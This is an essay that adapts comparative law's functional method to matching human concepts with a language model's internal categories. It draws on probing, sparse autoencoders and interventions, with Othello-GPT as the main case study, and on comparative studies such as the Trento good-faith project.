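# Using comparative law's functional method to match human concepts to a model's internal categories

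## How comparative lawyers match institutions, and the matching problem in neural networks

Comparative lawyers use the functional method to decide which institutions in different legal systems correspond to each other. The method matches institutions by the problem they help to solve, regardless of their names. A statute, a habit of the courts and an insurance scheme can be counterparts if they deal with the same problem. The method took shape in Germany in the 1920s and remains dominant in the field, though it has many critics.

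Researchers who study the insides of neural networks also have a matching task. During training, a language model learns to draw distinctions among its inputs, and nobody chooses or names those distinctions in advance. To learn whether a model registers that a statement is false, or that its own answer will mislead, researchers have to find out which of the model's distinctions, if any, corresponds to the human concept. Below, a *concept* is a human category, such as "true", "adoption" or "good faith". An *internal category* is a distinction that a model draws in its computations, whether or not people have a word for it. A *match* is a claim that a concept and an internal category, or two legal institutions, correspond in some stated respect.

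### From Rabel to Zweigert and Kötz

Early comparative lawyers mostly compared texts. The leading figures at the first World Conference of Comparative Law, held in Paris in 1900, hoped for a single law for the civilised world. Yet they considered only statutes comparable, which left out the English common law built up by judges case by case. Ingeborg Schwenzer tells this history in a chapter of Reimann and Zimmermann's *The Oxford Handbook of Comparative Law*. She dates the subject's real flourishing in Germany to Ernst Rabel, a scholar of Roman law who founded an institute for it in Munich in 1916. The Treaty of Versailles soon gave Rabel a practical reason to argue for comparative law. Its drafters had used Anglo-American and French legal terms without regard to German conceptions, and Rabel held that only comparison could make the text intelligible. In a 1924 speech, he criticised the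 comparison of isolated statutory rules as naive and argued that research should look at the problems the rules refer to and the solutions they propose.

According to *Conceptual Comparisons* (Brand, 2007), Rabel meant this approach to serve two purposes. The first was to help courts classify cases that cross borders. A court must decide what kind of question it faces before it can choose which country's law applies, and countries classify questions differently. A widow's claim, for example, may fall under inheritance law in one country and family law in another. The second purpose was to help draft a uniform law for the international sale of goods. Rabel expected a common or best solution to emerge once the drafters ignored each system's legal constructions and looked only at the law's actual consequences. That work led to the Hague uniform sales laws of 1964 and, through them, to the United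 Nations sales convention of 1980. Rabel never wrote the approach up as a general method. Max Rheinstein, a former assistant who left Germany for the United States in 1933, did the most to turn it into one.

Josef Esser gave the method a fuller theory in 1956. According to Michaels (2006), in *The Functional Method of Comparative Law*, Esser held that institutions are contingent while problems are universal, so an institution's function can serve as the *tertium comparationis*, the third thing against which two others are compared. On this view, different systems reach similar solutions by different means. Esser developed the idea of the *functional equivalent*, an institution that solves the same stated problem as another but may differ from it in every other respect.

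Konrad Zweigert and Hein Kötz put the functional method at the centre of *An Introduction to Comparative Law*, the textbook that both supporters and opponents treat as the standard statement of it. They require the comparatist to pose the opening question "in purely functional terms". The comparatist must then consider the solutions "cut loose from their conceptual context", seeing each only as an attempt to meet a particular need. Zweigert and Kötz add a presumption of similarity, the working rule that a foreign system will have some functional equivalent.

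None of these founders left a precise recipe, as Veigel (2021), in *Die funktionale Methode bei der Rechtsvergleichung*, points out. Later writers have filled the gap, and Oderkerk (2025), in *Methods of Comparative Legal Research*, treats a methodology as exactly that, a set of steps to take in a certain order. Put together, the usual accounts come to this:

1. Choose a practical problem and describe it.
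2. Report how each legal system deals with it.
3. Compare the solutions and list their similarities and differences.
4. Explain the differences.
5. Evaluate the solutions.

Accounts differ on the order of the first steps. In Brand's account, the comparatist chooses the problem before looking at any legal system, while Veigel lists the country reports before the wording of the problem.

*Comparative Law*, an encyclopedia entry on the field, gives an example of how names mislead. In English law a promise normally binds only if the other side gives something in return, which lawyers call *consideration*. German law has no such doctrine. A lawyer who searched the German Civil Code for the word or its nearest translation would find nothing, and might conclude that German law enforces any promise. A lawyer who instead asked how German law keeps people from being bound by promises they made in haste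 or did not mean seriously would find requirements of form, such as the rule that a promise to make a gift needs a notary. Consideration and the German form rules both caution the person who promises and give a court some sign that the promise was serious.

Searching by name also fails in the other direction. A German lawyer who looked for English "form requirements" would find the deed, a formal document that makes a promise binding without consideration, and could overlook consideration itself. Even the correct match holds only for the stated problem. Consideration has other functions in English law, such as determining which changes to an existing contract bind the parties, and the comparison so far has not shown that German form rules serve those functions too.

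Critics object to the functional method as a whole. Cultural comparatists see national law as an expression of a society's mentality, which outsiders cannot fully observe, and they reject the reduction of law to function. Brand objects to the functionalists' assumptions that law responds to social needs, that these needs are much alike everywhere, and that legal systems tend to resolve them in similar ways. These assumptions spare functionalists a good deal of sociological research. Brand also notes that the other social sciences began to abandon functionalism in the 1970s.

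### Seven meanings of "function"

Michaels thinks much of this quarrel comes from confusion about what "functional" means. Michaels argues that the name "the functional method" is wrong in three ways, because there are several methods, some have little to do with functions, and some are hardly methods. Michaels distinguishes seven concepts of functionalism across philosophy, sociology and law.

| Concept | What "function" means | Associated thinkers |
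|---|---|---|
| Finalism | A purpose that belongs to a thing's nature | Aristotle; Esser and James Gordley in comparative law |
| Adaptionism | An adaptation to social needs that helps an institution survive | Herbert Spencer, Rudolf von Jhering |
| Classical functionalism | An objective contribution to society, separate from the institution's origin and from anyone's goals | Émile Durkheim |
| Instrumentalism | The goal that a lawmaker pursues by means of a rule | Legal realists; Zweigert and Kötz, who call law "social engineering" |
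| Refined functionalism | An effect that research must establish in each case, whether people intend it (manifest) or fail to notice it (latent) | Robert Merton |
| Epistemological functionalism | A relation, as in mathematics, through which one understands a thing without asking for its essence | Ernst Cassirer |
| Equivalence functionalism | A relation between a problem and one of several possible responses to it | Niklas Luhmann |

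Michaels finds that comparative lawyers use all seven kinds of functionalism and pay little attention to whether they fit together. But the same result can mean different things under different kinds. Suppose two legal systems reach the same outcome in the same kind of case. A finalist can take this as a sign that the solution lies in the nature of the problem, and so as evidence for universal principles of law. An equivalence functionalist can conclude only that both systems have some way of dealing with the problem. A lawyer who treats the second conclusion as if it were the first will claim more than the comparison supports.

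Michaels rebuilds the method on equivalence functionalism alone, and the result has a simple structure. Borrowing from Cassirer, Michaels writes each finding as a combination of a problem *a*, a legal system *α* and an institution *β*. French law's response to the problem might be (*a*, *α*₁, *β*₁) and German law's (*a*, *α*₂, *β*₂). Three relations hold such a comparison together:

- a *similarity* relation between the problem in one society and the problem in the other, which is what allows the same *a* to stand in both combinations;
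- a *functional* relation, within each system, between the problem and the institution that responds to it;
- an *equivalence* relation between the institutions *β*₁ and *β*₂.

Whether two institutions are equivalent depends entirely on whether their societies face a similar problem and whether each institution addresses it, not on whether the institutions resemble each other. A match can therefore fail in more than one way. One of the societies may not have the problem. A society without capital markets, for example, has no shareholders to protect. Or the institution may not do what the comparatist supposes. Michaels asks how anyone knows that tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, exists to deter careless behaviour, when its function might be to compensate victims, or when it might be failing at both.

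England compensates people injured in car accidents largely through tort claims, while New Zealand uses an insurance scheme. The two systems are functionally equivalent with respect to compensation, but Michaels insists that this does not make them similar. They differ in doctrine, in cost and in their effect on how carefully people drive, and a society that chooses one rejects the other.

Equivalence functionalism is the version to apply to neural networks, and the reason comes from Michaels's own argument. Finalism, adaptionism and classical functionalism all imply, to some degree, that a given problem leads to a given kind of solution. If that were so, a network that solved a human problem should contain something much like the human concept, and a researcher could search for the concept directly. Equivalence functionalism treats an institution as one of several possible responses to a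 problem, so it allows for a network that handles the problem with a category no person would have thought of.

Michaels admits that this choice has drawbacks. Institutions that are equivalent with respect to a function are equally valuable with respect to that function, so the method needs a further standard to rank them, which greatly weakens the evaluation step. The reasoning is also circular, because comparatists understand institutions through problems but often recognise a problem only after seeing how a second system responds to it. Michaels accepts this circularity because comparative law, on this account, offers interpretations and does not test hypotheses as a natural science would. Interpretability researchers have less room to accept it, since they want to know what a network will do.

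### What researchers can observe in a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers. The list of numbers it computes at a given layer for a given input is called an *activation*. In a large language model, this list can contain thousands of numbers, and we can treat it as a point *h* in a space with one dimension per number. Any distinction the model makes between inputs at that layer must be a difference between their points.

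A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to detect a concept from these activations. To probe for truth, the researcher collects a few thousand statements that people have labelled true or false, runs them through the model, records the activation *h* for each, and fits a formula such as *p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers often score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means the probe more often ranks negative cases above positive ones.

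The weights *w* also define a *direction* in activation space along which the concept appears to vary. The further a point lies in this direction, the more likely the probe scores it as true rather than false.

Probing needs labels, so it can only look for concepts that the researcher already has. A *sparse autoencoder*, which needs no labels, is a second network trained to rebuild each activation *h* from a large set of units, called *features*, using only a few at a time. In a common form, training minimises ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁, where *ĥ* is the rebuilt activation, *f* lists how strongly each feature is active, and λ sets how heavily training penalises using many features at once. People, or another model, then look at the inputs that make a feature active and propose a description of it. This reverses the order of probing, because the candidate internal categories come first and the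 concepts are matched to them afterwards.

Both tools only observe. An *intervention* changes an activation while the model runs, so that the researcher can see the effect. One kind replaces the activation *h* with *h* + *cv*, where *v* is a chosen direction and *c* is the strength. Another copies in the activation from a different input. If a probe accurately predicts whether statements are true, but pushing the activation along the probe's direction doesn't change the model's answers, the model may represent the information without using it at that point.

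Researchers disagree about where in a network to look for a concept. Some early work found that single neurons often encode concepts people can understand, as *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) recounts, while other researchers argue that directions are easier to interpret and less tangled. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of the field, cautioned that concepts may not reliably line up with either. The survey also found that measures of similarity between two networks' representations often disagree. It described a benchmark based on the principle that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network does and ignore changes that do not. Two of the most popular measures, canonical correlation analysis and centered kernel alignment, each failed one half of that test, so similar activations are poor evidence that two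 networks work alike.

### Ontology identification

The matching problem also arose in the theory of artificial agents, where it began as a question about goals. An agent's *ontology* is its model of what the world contains and how it changes. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its model and which then adopts a better model. For example, an agent that has learned classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers specified through the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum mechanics, its new model may contain no atoms. In that case the goal no longer refers to anything, and the agent cannot plan until someone or something translates the goal into the terms of the new model.

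De Blanc's solution is a map between the old model, O₀, and the new one, O₁. The goal is a utility function *U* that gives every state of O₀ a number. If a map φ takes each state of O₁ to a state of O₀, or to a probability distribution over such states, then *U*∘φ gives every state of O₁ a number by translating it into the old model's terms and looking up its utility there.

The difficulty is choosing φ. De Blanc wants the choice to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. For models with finitely many states, the test is whether each can simulate the other. The map φ translates a state of the new model into the old one, the old model predicts the result of an action, and a second map, from O₀ to O₁, translates that prediction back. The result should be close to the new model's direct prediction for every action, and the same should hold in the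 opposite direction. The models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match when translated through the maps. De Blanc adds up the mismatches, using a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, and searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

In a small worked example, an agent believes it stands in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. After ten runs of the search from random starting points, the best map matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the new second cell to the old second, and the new fourth cell to the old third. It split the new middle cell almost evenly between the old second and third cells (0.503 to 0.496). The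 translated goal gives a utility of 1 to the right end and 0 to every other cell, as hoped.

The method succeeded partly because the goal was at an end of the corridor. The ends look different from the other cells, so they are easy to match. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second of the four cells, the same map would have given full value to the second of the five cells and about half value to the middle one. It is hard to say whether that matches the original goal. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it cannot be computed for large models.

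It also assumes that both models are available as explicit tables of states and transitions, but a trained network does not come with such tables. De Blanc notes that programmers will typically understand an ontology they designed, but may not understand one that an agent has learned from experience. This creates the problem of *ontology identification*, which is to find what in an AI system's model of the world corresponds to the things people care about. Eliciting Latent Knowledge, a later research problem, is how to get a model to report the information it has when people cannot check the answer.

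### The two tasks side by side

No published work appears to apply the functional method to a network's internal categories, though an informal precedent may exist on a blog or forum. In the closest study, *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots give equally accurate legal information in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Comparing answers about each city's statutes would not have worked, because the bodies of legislation differ in size and subject. They therefore took a functionalist approach and wrote 100 short scenarios based on real requests for legal advice, removing terms that would reveal a place, such as the American "DMV". They put each scenario to three models for each city, and lawyers checked the laws that the models cited. The rate of invented or misdescribed law differed significantly by place. They used the functional method to write fair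 test questions, and examined only the models' outputs. From here on, any parallel between law and networks without a named source is a proposal that neither comparative lawyers nor interpretability researchers have vouched for.

The network corresponds to the foreign legal system, and an internal category corresponds to a foreign institution. The label someone has given a feature, like the name of a legal doctrine, hints at where to look but is weak evidence of what the thing does. De Blanc's requirement that state labels not affect the map is close in spirit to the functional method's instruction to strip institutions of their doctrinal names. However, De Blanc tries to match two whole models at once, whereas the functional method takes a single problem and matches only what bears on it. Its task is therefore smaller, but the match holds only for that problem.

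Michaels's three relations also apply to neural networks, and the similarity of problems is the easiest to take for granted. People use "true" to pick out statements they can rely on when they act. A model trained to predict text has to predict what people write, which includes many false statements. For that task, distinguishing common assertions from rare ones may be more useful than distinguishing true from false. A probe trained on well-known facts would score well whichever distinction it tracked. Before asking which internal category serves the function of truth, a researcher therefore needs some reason to think that the model faces the problem that truth solves for people.

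The word "function" is as ambiguous here as it is in law. Saying that a feature is "for" detecting deception could mean that training preserved it because it helped, that the developers wanted it, or that it now contributes to the model's answers in a certain way. An intervention on the finished model can directly test only the last of these. Comparative lawyers sometimes describe comparison as their closest substitute for an experiment. With a network, researchers can run the experiment by changing one activation and repeating the same case with everything else held fixed.

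The procedure has seven steps when adapted to networks. It omits the evaluation of solutions because the aim is to find a match, not to decide whether people or the model have the better category.

| Step | In comparative law | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| State the problem | Describe the need without the home system's legal terms | Describe what the concept does for people without relying on its name or on a feature's label |
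| Collect evidence | Set standard cases; read the rules and the decisions | Run test inputs; compare the model's explanations with its activations and behaviour |
| Test the candidate | Ask whether the institution really deals with the problem | Intervene on the internal category and observe the effect |
| Record the match | Note which functions the institutions share and which they do not | Note where the category covers only part of the concept, or where several categories share its work |
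| Interpret a failed search | Check the question and widen the search before declaring a gap | Check the problem, the data and the tools before declaring the concept absent |
| Describe what has no name | Build terms that belong to neither legal system | Describe an internal category for which people have no word |
| Rely on the match | Apply it to a dispute that no one foresaw | Use it on inputs unlike those in the tests |

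## Stating what a concept does without using either side's name for it

The procedure starts with a written statement of the function used as the common reference point. Its wording determines which institutions or internal categories can count as a match, so an error here affects every later step. Comparative lawyers have identified several ways a function can be stated badly, even in neutral language that names no doctrines.

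### One institution, several functions

English tort law and New Zealand's accident insurance correspond as ways of compensating accident victims, but not in their cost or their effect on careful driving. Michaels adds that the choice between tort and insurance can affect how readily people sue, whether accidents create work for judges or insurers, and how much people rely on welfare. The claim that tort law corresponds to accident insurance is therefore incomplete unless it specifies compensation as the shared function.

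If the comparatist picks deterrence instead, the New Zealand counterpart of English tort law may be criminal law, which can punish careless drivers. Michaels uses this possibility to show how hard it is to say which country has the better law. Criminal trials cost money and take up court time, so evaluating one rule soon involves both legal systems as a whole. Matching is easier because it needs only one function, as long as the comparatist states that function before choosing the counterpart.

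### Problems that are too abstract or too specific

Michaels writes that the problems on a list of what all societies share can be too abstract or too specific. Every society needs stability, but it is too abstract a basis for comparison. Courts, schools and tax offices all contribute to it, so almost any institution would match any other. Shareholder protection is too specific for a society without capital markets. A comparatist who looked for it there would find nothing, and would learn little about how that society protects property.

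The remedy is to move up one level, to the more general problem behind the specific one. Michaels does not work this out for shareholders, but the more general question might be how a society protects people who hand their property to someone else to manage. Rules about guardians, partners or family elders then become candidates for comparison. The narrow question failed because a society needs to protect shareholders only if it raises money through shares. Michaels warns that specific problems cannot be deduced from general ones, since many specific problems depend on how a society has solved other problems. It therefore makes sense to move up only as far as necessary.

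Both mistakes are also possible with neural networks. "Helping to predict the next word" is too abstract a function for a language model's internal categories, because training rewards little else and nearly every category would qualify. "Avoiding the shame of being caught in a lie" is too specific, because it presupposes a social life that the network may not have. A usable function for part of the concept of deception might be tracking the difference between what a speaker believes and what they say. People need to do this when dealing with liars, and a network must do something like it to predict what liars in a story will say next.

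### Manifest and latent functions

People do not always know what their institutions do, which is why the sociologist Robert Merton separated manifest functions from latent ones. A legislature might pass a compensation law to pay accident victims, which is the law's manifest function. The law might also have the latent function of sustaining a large insurance industry that nobody planned.

Lawyers mostly work with manifest functions. Michaels points out that a judge must interpret a statute according to the function the legislature intended, even if the statute serves it badly, and that legislators cannot plan for a function they do not know about. Comparative lawyers come closer to latent functions when they look at what courts do rather than what courts say they do. But they have never settled which kind of function should be the common reference point. Rabel said both should, an answer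 Michaels calls somewhat opaque. Merton rejected the assumption that every institution has some vital function.

A statement of what a human concept does should therefore draw on how people use the concept as well as how they define it. For the network's side, researchers need a case in which they know the problem exactly and can check the answer, such as a board game.

### Othello-GPT: from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours"

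In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the network's only task was to predict the next move, without being given a board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

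Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes had an error rate above 20% at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. Probes with an extra non-linear layer reduced the error to 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the untrained network. They concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

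Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network but relabelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. This raised a linear probe's accuracy from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, also found that the new labels made linear probes work, even in a single-layer network.

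The labels mattered because a disc's colour is the product of two other quantities, which a linear probe cannot compute from their sum. For an occupied square, let *m* be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. With +1 standing for black, the disc's colour is *c* = *m* × *t*. No weighted sum of *m* and *t* equals their product, so a linear probe for colour will fail if the network represents *m* and *t* along separate directions. A non-linear probe can compute the product itself, so a match found with a very flexible probe may reflect the probe's computation more than the network's representation.

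The functional method would have favoured the second set of labels, which describe discs by owner rather than colour. The network had to predict legal moves, and the rule for legal moves is the same for both players and mentions only a player's own discs and the opponent's. Colour looks like the natural description to a person watching the game, but it matters only as a sign of ownership. Nanda and colleagues called the new labels "perfectly 'sensible'" in hindsight and took their discovery as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions". They did not use comparative law to find the labels, so the case illustrates the method's advice without testing it.

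Nanda and colleagues also checked that the network uses what the probe found. In 1,000 test positions, they changed the owner of one disc by adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting missing moves and wrongly included ones as errors. The network averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations alone. With Li and colleagues' more complicated method, which adjusts the activations step by step until a non-linear probe outputs the desired board state, the average was 0.12.

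### What later studies of the network added

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, showed that the original labels had been less informative than their scores suggested. Garg built a baseline that uses no activations at all. It knows which player placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but it ignores every flip. For black, white and empty, this baseline reached an accuracy of 0.80, while the linear probe reached only 0.74. The probe's score therefore gave no evidence that the network keeps track of flips. For "mine", "yours" and empty, the baseline reached 0.81 and the linear probe 0.99. Garg expresses such results as the share of the possible improvement that a probe achieves:

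*U* = (probe − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The ceiling in Othello is 1, because the moves fully determine the board. On this measure, the linear probe with the new labels achieved 92% of the possible improvement. A good description of the category therefore has to mention flips, since knowing who placed each disc is a different and much easier task.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for the rules themselves in the network's activations. Linear probes separated legal moves from illegal ones and distinguished three kinds of illegal move: placing a disc on an occupied square, placing one that traps nothing, and making a move that only the opponent could legally make. Recognising the last kind requires knowing which player owns each disc, so the result fits the "mine" and "yours" description. Cao and colleagues did not intervene on the directions the probes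 found, so their result does not show that the network uses them.

Other features of the network besides the board also help to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. When they subtracted it for one such disc, the predictions moved towards what would be legal without the flip, with 0.49 errors per position against 1.69 without the intervention. They also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. By that stage of the game, few squares are empty and many of those are legal, so a simpler rule about empty squares and their neighbours may be enough. Interventions on the board still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors against 1.99. The network may therefore contain functional equivalents, just as New Zealand may deter careless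 driving in more than one way.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, questioned whether representing the board was the right function to look for. They trained several kinds of network on Othello, then retrained them on small sets of new tasks to see which positions the networks would treat alike. The networks tended to give similar answers for different boards that had the same legal moves. When a network was retrained to output the whole board, it made mistakes, but the mistaken board frequently had the same legal moves as the true one. This experiment measures how networks learn new tasks, so it does not contradict the accurate probes of the original network, but it suggests that "finding the legal moves" is a better statement of the function than "representing the board".

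### Removing names by averaging across languages

Another way to avoid names is to describe the same thing in several languages and keep only what the descriptions have in common. O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025), in *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this with a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. They used 16 formal catalogues of terms for organising conferences. Different catalogues contain terms for the same thing, such as "Author", and experts had already identified 174 matching pairs.

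O'Reilly and colleagues turned each term's entry into a short English text and used an automatic service to translate it into French and Chinese. They ran every version through the model and recorded which sparse autoencoder features activated. For each term, they kept only the features active in both English and the other language, and averaged their strengths. They then measured how similar the resulting lists were for each pair of terms, and how well that similarity correlated with the known matches.

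| Text | English only | English and French | English and Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Longer description | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Averaging improved the correlation in every case, though only slightly for the longer descriptions in French. O'Reilly and colleagues interpret the improvement as a sign that the remaining features are closer to the pure concept, but the features themselves do not look closer to it. For the longer description of "Author", three features remained after averaging English and Chinese. Their automatic descriptions refer to the text fragment "Sant", numerical outputs and the letter "N", none of which has any obvious connection with writing.

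Automatic descriptions are often poor, so this does not prove that the features are irrelevant. But the texts followed a fixed pattern, with phrases such as "is a SubClassOf", and the translations kept much of it. Features that respond to this pattern could survive the averaging and make terms with similar entries look alike. The data set is also small, as O'Reilly and colleagues acknowledge. A more basic limitation is that averaging removes names without defining the function a feature must perform to count as a match, so researchers can use it only to find candidate features.

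### Purposes, needs and training objectives

The analogy with law weakens when we ask where a network's functions come from. A legislature has purposes, which its debates may record. A society has needs, at least according to the sociologists whom comparative lawyers follow. A network has a training objective, a formula that scores its outputs. Othello-GPT's objective rewarded it for giving a high probability to the next move in the game and contained no terms for discs, players or the board. By Merton's definition, all the functions of the network's internal categories were latent until researchers discovered them.

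A natural guess is that training preserves a category only where it improves the prediction being made. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found that this is too simple. They distinguish three routes by which training can teach a network to represent something at a given point in a sequence:

- *Direct learning*: the information improves the very next prediction.
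- *Pre-caching*: the network retrieves the information later, for a prediction further on.
- *Circuit sharing*: the network uses the same weights at every point, so a computation that helps at one point also runs at others.

Rofin and colleagues trained a network on Othello and separated the squares that affected the legal next moves from those that did not. Linear probes were more accurate on the first group but still did better than chance on the second. Direct learning helped the network learn the first group but had no detectable effect on the second. Pre-caching and circuit sharing explained why the network learned the second group.

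A category can therefore be active without contributing to the next output. A researcher who defined its function by that output alone would call it useless, much as a lawyer might dismiss a rule because it doesn't decide the present case. The statement of function should cover every situation in which the category might help, and a test should look at later outputs as well as the next one.

### A written specification

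Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a common philosophical view of what makes an internal state represent something. On this view, the state must have the right causal role in a working system, which includes both its causes and its effects. This suggests that a specification should have one entry for when the category should be active and another for what it should change. A third entry, for what the category should ignore, excludes close competitors. For truth, that entry would include the wording of a sentence, since Garg found that wording alone predicts the labels almost perfectly in some data sets that researchers use to find truth directions.

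The same form can work for any concept. The right-hand column shows it filled in for an Othello disc without the words "black", "white", "mine" or "yours".

| Entry | Question to answer | Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | What does the category help to work out? | Which squares the player to move may legally take |
| Active when | In which situations should the category be present? | The disc on a given square, after all flips so far, belongs to the player to move |
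| Changes | What should follow if we alter the category and nothing else? | The predicted moves should become the legal moves on a board where that disc belongs to the opponent |
| Ignores | Which differences should have no effect? | The colour its owner plays, who first placed the disc, the order of moves that led to the position, and whether a move is good strategy |

This version benefits from hindsight. In a new case, researchers should write the specification before they see any probe scores, or they may describe whatever the probe found. Garg gives similar advice about choosing the target and the baseline.

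The specification suggests further tests, even though it was written in hindsight. Cao and colleagues describe an earlier finding that a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another, although both openings led to the same board. That version would fail the requirement to ignore move order, whereas the version trained on random games treated such boards alike.

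Another test concerns skipped turns, which occur when a player has no legal move. Nanda and colleagues assigned "mine" and "yours" by counting turns, with black to move on odd turns and white on even ones. After a skipped turn, the count no longer matches the player to move, and the list of moves given to the network does not mark the skip. Garg found that the network still predicted a legal move 98.67% of the time in such positions, compared with 99.94% overall. Probing those positions could show whether the category follows the player to move, as the specification requires, or only whether the turn is odd or even.

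## Collecting evidence from test cases, stated rules and actual decisions

After stating a function, a comparatist has to find out how each legal system performs it. Local lawyers tend to answer that question with their own system's doctrines, which can differ from what its courts do. Comparatists therefore learned to ask about cases.

### Putting the same facts to every system

In 1957, Rudolf Schlesinger of Cornell University began a study of how contracts are formed in legal systems around the world, which was published in two volumes in 1968. According to Bussani (2022), in *European Administrative Law*, lawyers from India, Poland, Norway and elsewhere had to understand each question in the same way and give answers complete enough to compare without further explanation. Schlesinger's questions therefore described a case and asked what the result would be. Questions about doctrine would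 have failed because each lawyer would have read their terms through a different legal system.

The cases had to mention every fact that could affect the result in any of the systems, even one that most of the systems officially ignored. This forced lawyers to consider factors that influence their own courts without appearing in the stated rules.

Bussani's example concerns offers. In some systems a person who makes an offer can normally withdraw it before the other side accepts, while in others the offer normally binds them for a time. In English law, a posted acceptance normally takes effect when the letter is sent, so the person who made the offer can no longer withdraw it while the letter is on its way. This rule protects people who have already accepted, and a similar concern leads other systems to make the offer itself binding. A questionnaire limited to withdrawal would have missed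 this similarity, because the English rule concerns when an acceptance takes effect.

Ugo Mattei and Mauro Bussani took up the method in 1993 at the University of Trento. Their Common Core project, which has involved more than 300 scholars, looks for common ground in European contract, tort and property law. In a speech to its first general meeting, Mattei and Bussani (1995), in *The Trento Common Core Project*, compared the work to drawing a map, as opposed to planning a city: they wanted to describe European law accurately without making it more uniform. Contributors answer each case at three levels:

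- *Operative rules*: how the courts would decide the case, and whether statutes, scholars and custom point to the same result.
- *Descriptive formants*: the reasons lawyers give for the result, and any rules outside private law on which it depends, such as rules of evidence.
- *Metalegal formants*: policy, economic conditions, social values and the way the courts are organised.

### Good faith in thirty cases

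The project's first completed study was Zimmermann and Whittaker (2000), *Good Faith in European Contract Law*. The topic suited the method because some legal systems have a general principle of good faith and others do not. Section 242 of the German Civil Code requires debtors to perform their obligations in good faith. Zimmermann and Whittaker describe this as an open norm, whose content is settled only as courts apply it. English law has traditionally had no such principle and uses separate, narrower rules to reach many of the same results. Searching for the term "good faith" would therefore have found a great deal of material in German law and almost none in English law.

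Zimmermann and Whittaker chose thirty situations in which at least some legal systems would apply good faith. The situations included perishing food, late rent, a bank's mistake in crediting a customer and a request for medical records. Contributors analysed each one under the law of fifteen jurisdictions, according to the law bookseller Wildy, and the editors added comparative observations after each case.

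Zimmermann, in *Comparative Law and the Europeanization of Private Law*, later described the outcome as "a considerable harmony of result", which the systems reached through a great variety of doctrines. The remaining differences did not follow the usual division between common law and civil law (the mostly codified tradition of continental Europe), so a system's family was a poor guide to how it would decide.

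Zimmermann's summary gives an overall judgement of the harmony without quantifying it. Even an exact count would need careful interpretation, because the editors picked situations where they expected good faith to matter rather than sampling all contract disputes at random. A different thirty cases could have produced more or less agreement, so the study is better evidence of how particular problems are solved than of how similar European contract laws are overall.

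### When one legal system gives several answers

The Trento questionnaire also drew on the work of the Italian comparatist Rodolfo Sacco, who borrowed the word *formant* from phonetics. A legal formant is one of the elements that make up a rule of law, such as a statute, a scholar's definition, the reasons in a judgment or the actual decision. Bussani explains that these elements often conflict, and that only a system's own lawyers assume they form a coherent whole. Conflicts can also occur within a single source. Mattei and Bussani note that the summary printed above a judgment may not fit the real ground of the decision, and that a code's general definition may not fit its detailed rules. The most influential formant also varies from system to system.

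Good faith in German law shows how widely the formants can differ. According to Kötz in *The Jurisdiction of Choice*, almost every German judgment on interpreting a contract or filling its gaps refers to section 242. Kötz attributes these references to the style in which German judges write. Most of the cases fall under distinct rules that the courts developed under the heading of section 242 and that now apply independently of it. An advocate who cited only the section, and not those rules, would be doing a poor job. Someone who judged the importance of good faith by counting citations would greatly overestimate it.

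Hesselink (2010), in *The Concept of Good Faith*, goes further and argues that good faith is no longer a norm. Lawyers usually say that good faith makes the law specific, supplements it and corrects it. Hesselink points out that these are a judge's ordinary tasks, so any new rule could be based on good faith. In his view, referring to good faith gives "cover" to judges who feel uncomfortable about openly making law. If he is right, a comparatist should look for the English equivalent of each rule that German courts have developed in the name of good faith, rather than for an equivalent of good faith itself.

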